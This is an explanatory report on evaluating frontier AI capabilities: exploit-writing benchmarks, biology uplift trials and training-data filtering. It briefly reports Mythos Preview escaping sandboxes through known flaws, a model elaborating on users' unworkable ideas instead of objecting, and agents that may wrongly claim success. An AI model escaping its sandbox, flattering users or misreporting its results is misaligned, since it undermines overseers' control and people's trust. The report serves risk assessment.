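Software flaws also come in familiar types, and attackers reuse familiar techniques. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview used well-understood techniques, although the flaws and the ways it combined them were new. They credit language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and note that most human experts reuse known types of flaw too.

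A model that discovers a zero-day can't have recalled the answer, but it may have recalled the technique. The answer here is the particular flaw or a working exploit for it, which is a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software shouldn't allow. The technique is a type of mistake or a general method of attack.

The difference matters for risk because an attacker can use a remembered exploit only against computers that haven't installed the fix, while a model that can apply remembered techniques to unfamiliar code can keep finding flaws that have no fix yet.

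### Unknown flaws, recent patches and older flaws

Researchers test models on three kinds of flaw, and the model starts with different material in each case.

| What the model works from | Could it recall the answer? | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with an unknown flaw | No, if the flaw really is unknown | Where the flaw is and how to exploit it |
| A recent patch for a known flaw | No, if the patch is newer than the training data | What the patch fixed and how to exploit it |
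| An older public flaw | Yes | Possibly very little |

A patch is an update that fixes a flaw. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch, and then attack people who haven't installed the patch.

The recent-patch test is closest to pure reasoning over provided materials, because the patch points to the mistake. The unknown-flaw test draws more on recall of techniques, because the model has to decide which kinds of mistake to look for in a large body of code. A result on an older public flaw could reflect any mix of recall and reasoning, because a model might repeat a published exploit or, if it never saw one, work everything out from the code. In all three tests, the agent can usually run the software to check its ideas, so tool use also contributes to the result.

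### Results for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times each, and the model solved them every time. It also reproduced 83% of the 1,507 older flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A saturated test can't show how far ahead a model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this caused confusion when people compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum, even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

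Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws by giving the model a program's source code on a computer with no internet access, so it could not look up solutions online. They essentially told it to find a security vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file. The copies read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote reports, which another copy reviewed.

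Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It was the most serious OpenBSD flaw found in about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Outsiders could check few of these claims at first, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic hired security professionals to review reports by hand, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 reviewed reports.

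The model could also exploit some of what it found. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, it took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so for none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits and had a complete, working one by the next morning. This suggests large uplift, but nobody measured what the same engineers could have done without the model.

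An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users haven't fixed. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18 recent patches for the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages, and 21 for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. For each patch, the models first tried to crash the unpatched software by triggering the flaw, then to build a working exploit.

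| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits (of 18) | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Both models received the same patches and performed fairly similarly at causing crashes, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning a crash into an exploit. Knowledge of the particular flaw probably doesn't explain this gap, since the patch gave both models most of that knowledge. Mythos Preview may have known more techniques, been better at combining them, or both.

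This reading depends on the flaws being newer than the models' training data. Xiao and colleagues state that this is true of the Windows flaws for every model they tested, but they don't say so for the Firefox flaws. Most of the Firefox fixes are probably newer than Mythos Preview's training data too. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview and other models in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, and they give January 1, 2026 as the latest training cut-off among them. Mozilla released the patched versions of Firefox in late February and late March, and the median fix had become public 19 days before its release.

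Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. Attackers exploited all 12 after the cut-off date, so the models couldn't have learned about those attacks in training. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every one, with eight attempts at each. It had to find the flaws itself, which makes this close to an unknown-flaw test, even though the flaws were public by then.

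### How the tests differed from real attacks

In the Firefox patch test, the models attacked the browser's code engine in isolation. In the full browser, an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The models also had versions of the engine that report memory errors, and they started each exploit attempt from a crash that a model had already found.

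The Windows test used a complete operating system, but the models already had its exact version number and an ordinary user account on it. Xiao and colleagues set the system to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which made errors easier to notice. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The tasks were harder because the models had no internet access and the researchers had removed Mozilla's own tests from the Firefox patches. Such tests can show how to trigger a flaw.

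In an older Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. This test also left out the browser's sandbox, and almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Across this test and a version without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws. The 181 successes therefore show that it could exploit a few flaws very reliably, rather than a wide variety of them.

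*ExploitGym* (2026) measured the effect of defences more directly. It gave agents known flaws, each with an input that triggers it. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours, and GPT-5.5 did so in 120. Turning the defences on reduced success rates substantially, but not to zero.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also completed 69 ExploitGym tasks by using a different flaw from the one it was given. It can't have done this by recalling a solution for the intended flaw, though it might have recognised another known flaw.

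Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was very good at escaping a sandbox through known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders and little monitoring. The model failed in a simulation of an industrial control network, although a larger computing budget might have helped.

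### How ExploitBench looked for memorised solutions

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 public flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Each model received the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch. These are the materials a patch test would provide, but the flaws are old enough to have public write-ups.

A program graded how far each attempt progressed, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, with V8's normal defences on. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 flaws in at least one of three attempts. None of the eight publicly available models reached it in the standard set-up, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own agent program. Success at the lowest levels means little, because the patch shows where the faulty code is and many patches include a test that partly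 triggers the flaw.

The instructions named each flaw by its public identifier, which could help a model recall a write-up. To guard against copying, the grader ran every submission several times and changed certain values between runs, so a submission that relied on a fixed value from a write-up would fail. A later audit found 429 submissions with such fixed values, and none had earned credit for them.

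Lee and Brumley also examined records of the agents' work. In the reliable attempts that got past the first crash, agents read the patch, identified what it affected and used that to build their exploit. They drew on general techniques from training, much as a human specialist would, and did not reproduce a known exploit word for word. Lee and Brumley claim that their grading doesn't reward recalled solutions, but they don't claim to have ruled them out in every case.

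Even this narrower claim seems too strong. Changing the values stops an exact copy of an exploit from working, but a well-written exploit can find the values as it runs, so a model that remembered one could adapt it to the test and pass. The 429 rejected submissions are also weak evidence of memorisation, because many of the fixed values could have been guesses or values the agent had found in an earlier run.

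One case provides better evidence that Mythos Preview went beyond published solutions. The public exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with someone who had written an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about it. The researchers chose this case because it was impressive, so it shows what the model can do but not how often.

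The types of flaw on which models succeeded are harder to interpret. Most public models got furthest on a type with a short, documented route to an exploit. They may have relied on remembered documentation, but the relevant code is also smaller and easier to reason about. Mythos Preview succeeded on several types.

Evaluators can also deal with memorisation by asking questions whose answers have never been public. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), agents judge whether known flaws are exploitable in particular software. Security experts wrote the answers, so an agent can search the web for background but can't look up the answer. A check also found no meaningful evidence that models had memorised the code changes behind the questions. This approach works better for testing judgements about a flaw than for testing exploit writing, because a working exploit may already be public.

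### Newer models in late 2026

Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on several of these tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on the older Firefox test, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. On ExploitBench, it reached the top level in 222 of 410 runs.

However, the dates no longer rule out recall on these tests. Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, four months after Mozilla released the Firefox fixes. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May, along with records of the public models' attempts. Mythos 5.1 could have learned some answers in training, though nothing in its results shows that it did.

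Anthropic's test on fully patched open-source software is less exposed to this problem because the model receives no clue about any flaw. Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 programs, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. All three found some flaw in about 80% of attempts, so Mythos 5.1's advantage was again in building exploits. However, Anthropic chose starting points where it already knew some input caused a crash, so some of the flaws may not have been new.

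Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that the model's skill at them probably comes from general improvement. This fits the view that better reasoning matters more than remembered answers, but general training data also contain a lot of security writing that the model could be recalling.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" from Mythos 5.1. The following month, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks produced by an unreleased research model. The attacks affected Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and needed little or no action from the user. The missing defences in the earlier Firefox tests are therefore no longer a good reason to doubt that models can attack widely used products.

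Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Because these flaws were public, either model might have remembered some of them. Mozilla's experience is more informative about new discoveries. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws to find.

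Another outside check comes from pancake, the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake describes testing all 372 reports received from Anthropic's scanning service and finding no false positives. The maintainer had used automated testing for years and had already fixed the flaws that an OpenAI tool found earlier in 2026. The maintainer gives much of the credit to Anthropic's agent software, which runs the program and confirms each finding, so tool use probably contributed a good deal to the accuracy of the reports.

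That confirmation matters because a model can be right about a flaw for the wrong reasons. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that named the correct type of flaw but misunderstood what one function did. It also reports that explanations from four leading models often contained invented facts or unverifiable assumptions about the code. A reproducible crash or working exploit is stronger evidence, because the software has to behave as the model predicted.

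Software with a logic flaw breaks one of its own implicit rules while appearing to run normally, so automated tools rarely notice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find these flaws, and the simplest methods worked best. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the work found new flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler, which turns Rust code into programs.

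Anthropic tested historical and unknown logic flaws separately. Researchers can count how many historical flaws a model misses because they know what there is to find, but the model may recall some of them. It can't recall a published answer for an unknown flaw, but nobody knows how many of those it missed.

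## What kind of help raises people's performance?

To measure how much Claude Mythos Preview helped the engineers who asked it for exploits, Anthropic would have needed a trial comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. Few companies had run such a trial by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one by Anthropic and none by the other six.

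### What an internet-only group discounts

In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic argues that researchers should compare AI with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

Using a comparison group with only internet access keeps researchers from crediting the model with facts that people could have found themselves. Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts. A novice gets two of them with no help, 14 with a search engine, and 17 with a search engine and a model. The model seems to add 15 facts over having no help, but it adds only three over having a search engine.

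The remaining difference includes more than reasoning. A model might recall a fact that is hard to find with a search engine, explain a paper the person has already found, work through the person's data or point out a mistake. A trial with two groups measures the combined effect of these kinds of help. To separate them, researchers have to look at the participants' prompts, the models' outputs and where each attempt failed.

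Internet access without AI is also becoming an artificial condition, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. In the two largest biology trials, the researchers disabled or blocked these answers for the control group. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. These baselines are suitable for measuring how much AI has added in total, but they overstate what one new model adds for someone who could otherwise use last year's model.

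### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far comes from the research nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that imitate the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself. Earlier hands-on trials were short or had ten or fewer participants.

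The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, chose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

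The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
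| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There were too few successes to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

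Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than occurred, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To use more of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed without a language model, about 28% would succeed with one, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. It still suggests that the language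 models of mid-2025 gave novices a modest advantage on most tasks, and that an enormous advantage is unlikely.

The intermediate steps show more clearly what kind of help the models gave. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the last step of joining DNA. People with models also took about six days less to succeed at growing cells, a task for which they could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models.

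To help participants join DNA, a model had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials as well as give instructions. The models often got the analysis and the recommendations wrong. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but they asked for the right ones about as often.

Using the models more did not seem to help either. The amount of text people exchanged with them did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for one to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

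### Wrong advice before the laboratory work

Eight months after Hong and colleagues published their results, SecureBio and RAND re-examined the records to find out why the models hadn't helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the first part of the DNA task, which participants could complete entirely on a computer. They had a set of DNA pieces with known sequences and two target designs, and had to work out which pieces would make each design and which method would join them.

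Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people succeeded. It therefore looked as though 44 people had the right materials and then failed in the laboratory, which would make hands-on skill the main obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found a different explanation in the laboratory notebooks. Many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In the final attempts, 27 of the 60 people used an unsuitable combination of pieces, and another four had suitable pieces but chose the wrong method. Only the other 29 made choices that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% calculated from the original count.

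The 31 unworkable choices were failures to reason over provided materials. The participants already had the sequences and could have worked out which pieces fitted together by comparing them carefully. They didn't need to find an obscure fact or have manual skill. General knowledge of joining methods still mattered, especially for the four people who had the right pieces but the wrong method.

Some of these failures come from the users. A model can compare sequences only if the user supplies them and asks a sensible question. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality questions much worse than newer models do, and novices are the most likely to ask such questions. Testing a model with an expert's carefully worded question would have missed this weakness.

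Hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice did not succeed. The 41% is an upper estimate of how many others would have succeeded with better advice, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, well above the internet-only group's 18%. But the reanalysis covers only people with models, so we can't tell how many people in the internet-only group made the same mistake.

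Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, and conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. But better advice wouldn't have removed the difficulties in the laboratory.

Newer models still have trouble writing complete plans for joining DNA. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on designing such experiments and writing the full procedure. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27.0% of the procedure-writing tasks and failed 14 of the 50 tasks in all ten attempts. Failed plans tended to be nearly right but contain an error that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. Missing basic knowledge was rarely the cause. These tasks may be harder than the simplified one in the Active Site trial, so both findings can be true. Newer models choose the right pieces more reliably, but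 a novice who follows their whole plan may still fail.

### When people hold the models back

People gained much more from models on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, estimate that accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. They describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the probability of a correct answer.

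The estimate has a wide margin of error, from 2.63 to 6.87, partly because few people took part. Ten people without a science background worked through the question sets over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, mostly did one long task each.

Models alone often scored much higher than the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, models scored 60.5% and assisted novices 42.2%. On a private test of molecular biology, models scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. A person who copied a good model's answers would have matched its score, so people must have lost some of the benefit by asking poor questions, trusting the wrong model or overruling correct answers. In these tests, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

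The Active Site trial shows why deferring to a model isn't always a good strategy. When the models recommended the wrong pieces of DNA, a participant who trusted them could spend days on an attempt that could not work. Deferring helps when the model is usually right, but a novice will struggle to judge whether it is.

The main exception to the models' lead was Humanity's Last Exam, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1% alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore come from looking up solutions.

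Participants also found a few LAB-Bench questions online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and are confident that the participants complied. Both groups could search the web, so looking up answers would probably have raised both groups' scores and made the models' contribution harder to see.

Some of the help models give may come from finding information. In the long virology task, for which both groups received the key published paper, people with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It was the only one of the eight task sets on which models didn't raise the average score, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because both groups had the paper.

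If they are right, models helped novices find or recall the right information more than they helped them understand it. The evidence is thin, because no group of novices did the task without the paper. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. The models working alone were not given the paper and had to find suitable sources themselves, so their scores on this task aren't directly comparable with the novices'.

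Participants' accounts also suggest that the models helped mostly by providing information. Of the participants who had models, 93.5% used them for research and 80.5% for direct answers to important questions. When asked what had helped most, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose spotting errors.

An analysis of what the participants wrote suggests that they underrated error-spotting. Access to models raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, but it did not significantly change how often people explained or researched things independently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explaining or gathering information. This conclusion is tentative because language models labelled the responses and the increase could plausibly be anywhere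 from 6 to 67 points. If it holds, much of the models' value lies in checking a novice's work, which a search engine cannot easily do.

Safeguards did little to limit the help people got. Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no indication of trouble getting past the safeguards.

### Trained biologists and Mythos Preview

Anthropic has also tested people who have a PhD-level background in biology but no experience with weapons. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, it gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus is difficult to work with, but a method has been public for some time. Graders checked 18 points where a single mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

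| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete one. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures notable. The groups are small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so minor differences between models mean little.

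The agents working alone did about as well as the biologists using the same model, so on this task a biologist's training added little to what the model could write by itself. The agents had a wider choice of tools than the biologists, but every protocol they wrote still had three to five critical failures. More access to information did not prevent these failures, which suggests that the model was poor at judging what would work. Five runs are too few to be sure.

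The model could search the web in both conditions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the help came from its memory. Anthropic compares people's performance with and without the model, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to release it, but not for deciding what to remove from its training data.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model tended to elaborate on it instead of objecting. Every participant had the model, so the trial can't measure uplift directly, but the experts thought the results resembled those for earlier models.

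Several of the specialists who questioned the model in Anthropic's red-teaming exercise said that it helped most in the fields they knew least about. One warned that this impression might be partly false, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Hong and colleagues suggest a similar reason why models do so well on expert-written questions yet help novices so little in the laboratory. An expert can reject a bad suggestion and ask a better question, but a novice may not know that anything is wrong.

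### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers think a lack of practical experience would stop most novices even if a model gave them perfect instructions. The Active Site trial is the best evidence for this. Even with leading models, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, only 18% of participants produced the virus. The 17 people who made a workable choice but still failed at joining DNA had trouble with something else. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping samples sterile or judging cells by eye more easily from a demonstration than from text, which would explain why both groups valued YouTube highly.

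Anthropic also warns of a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. The procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts, so a perfect score would not have meant that the biologists could perform it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the barrier is weaker than it sounds because "tacit knowledge" covers several things. Some is judgement that experts could write down but usually don't. Some is physical skill, such as handling small volumes of liquid. Some belongs to a group, such as a laboratory's own way of doing things.

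They rank these skills by how long they take to learn. By their estimate, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection.

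The evidence offered that many people can learn these skills includes the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022. It also includes the roughly 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home. This evidence is weaker for someone working alone, because most of these people have teachers, experienced colleagues or teammates.

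The Active Site trial tested people without such support, and its results favour each side on different tasks. Of the people who had only the internet, 55% succeeded at growing cells, far more than the researchers had expected for a skill that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues' claim that novices can pick up basic techniques quickly. But the low success rates for joining DNA and producing the virus show that basic techniques were not enough to complete the whole sequence.

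In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than Jia and colleagues, concluding from examples of models' guidance that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples show what a model can explain, but not whether a novice would ask for good guidance, recognise it or manage to follow it. In the Active Site trial, models with impressive test scores often gave advice that didn't work.

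The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis weakens but does not eliminate the case for a tacit-knowledge barrier. Of the 27 people who used the wrong pieces of DNA, 23 had appeared to lack laboratory skill, but their mistake came earlier. Better models can correct such mistakes. How much they can help with the remaining 17 failures depends on the cause. A model could help someone who misread a result or skipped a step, especially if they sent it a photograph, but it can do less for someone with clumsy technique.

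The trial also differs from a real attempt in ways that could make its results overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Participants had a laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't ask anyone for help or study outside their sessions, and they had 156 hours of access, about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined person could continue for much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* notes that judging the wider risk requires assumptions about factors outside the trial, so people who accept its results can still disagree about the danger.

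### From advice to agents that do the work

In computer security, a person can hand over the practical work to an AI as well as the planning. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests at RAND that used the same capture-the-flag challenges. In the first round, participants had up to eight hours and could ask leading chatbots from August 2025 for advice. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift. Novices almost never solved the harder challenges, and neither did technically skilled participants, some of whom had a background in security.

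In the second round, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running its models as agents, using the Sonnet and Opus models available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process stopped responding.

A chatbot user has to understand each suggestion, type the right command, interpret the result and report back accurately, and a novice can go wrong at any step. An agent runs the command and reads the error message itself, so the user mainly needs to install the program and describe the goal. This removes much of the performance loss that Zhang and colleagues observed when novices used models that could have done better alone.

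The second round switched from chatbots to agents, but it also used models that were about eight months newer. RAND did not test the older models as agents or the newer ones as chatbots. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better reasoning or broader knowledge of security instead of the ability to act, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

The second round also had no novices. The researchers ran the agents themselves, so they did not test their conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. The conclusion is reasonable, given how little guidance the agents needed, but a novice might have trouble noticing that an agent had stalled or had wrongly claimed success.

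In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the target computer, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a sign that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Because of the head start, the agent's result doesn't show how well it would have done from the beginning.

The challenges used passive targets, with nobody watching for an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues think tests of this kind are close to saturation and that future ones should include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They add that AI may be making defenders better at their work, which tests of attackers alone can't measure.

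## What does filtering training data prevent?

None of these trials compared models that had learned about a hazardous subject with models that had not. That comparison requires two models that differ only in their training data, so researchers have to train both from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance*, the study that audited WMDP's answer options.

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage often called mid-training, included more instructional and specialist documents. The researchers wanted some models to lack the biology knowledge that WMDP tests but match the others in all other knowledge.

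### A filter in two stages

The first stage automatically checks every document against a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms. To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, using scientific papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as relevant. About 92% of the general web documents passed this check and stayed in the training data.

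In the second stage, a small language model estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. If the subject were baking, for example, the word search would flag a restaurant review that mentions sourdough and proving, but the model could clear the review because it doesn't teach anyone to bake. The word search takes little computation and handles most of the documents, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

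O'Brien and colleagues tried a stronger and a weaker filter. The stronger filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocked terms. These documents made up 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the mid-training text. The weaker filter treated the general text the same way but used both stages on the mid-training text, removing 4.96% of it. All the models still trained on the same number of tokens.

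| Test | No filter | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score 25% on either WMDP test. The filtered models scored about that when they couldn't compare the answer options. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may come from general biology that the filter was never meant to remove, and some from skill at spotting likely answers.

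General ability barely changed. The weaker filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The models were small and knew little of the subject even without filtering. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model could answer about half of the original WMDP biology questions, far fewer than GPT-4 could in 2024. The study therefore can't show how much a far larger model would work out from the biology left after filtering, as the best agent seems to have done on ABC-Bench's novel problem.

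The researchers also tried teaching the models incorrect biology by adding false versions of the labelled papers, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the mid-training text. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. False papers can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect the models became familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. If so, a higher WMDP score after retraining doesn't always mean a model has regained the missing knowledge.

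### Resistance to retraining

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so filtering protects it only to the extent that the missing knowledge is hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on about 300 million tokens of the labelled papers for 10,000 steps. This was a demanding test because WMDP's questions came from the same collection of papers. Every model improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one.

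The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after the main training. Circuit breaking trains small additions to several of the model's layers, using one set of harmless documents and one set of hazardous ones. This training keeps the model's internal activity close to the original when it reads a harmless document, but makes the activity as different as possible when it reads a hazardous one, which disrupts any further processing of the hazardous subject.

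Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before any fine-tuning. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers brought the score back to the level of the unfiltered model. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, though it did not raise the filtered models' scores. One would expect this if circuit breaking blocks the use of facts that are still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn them.

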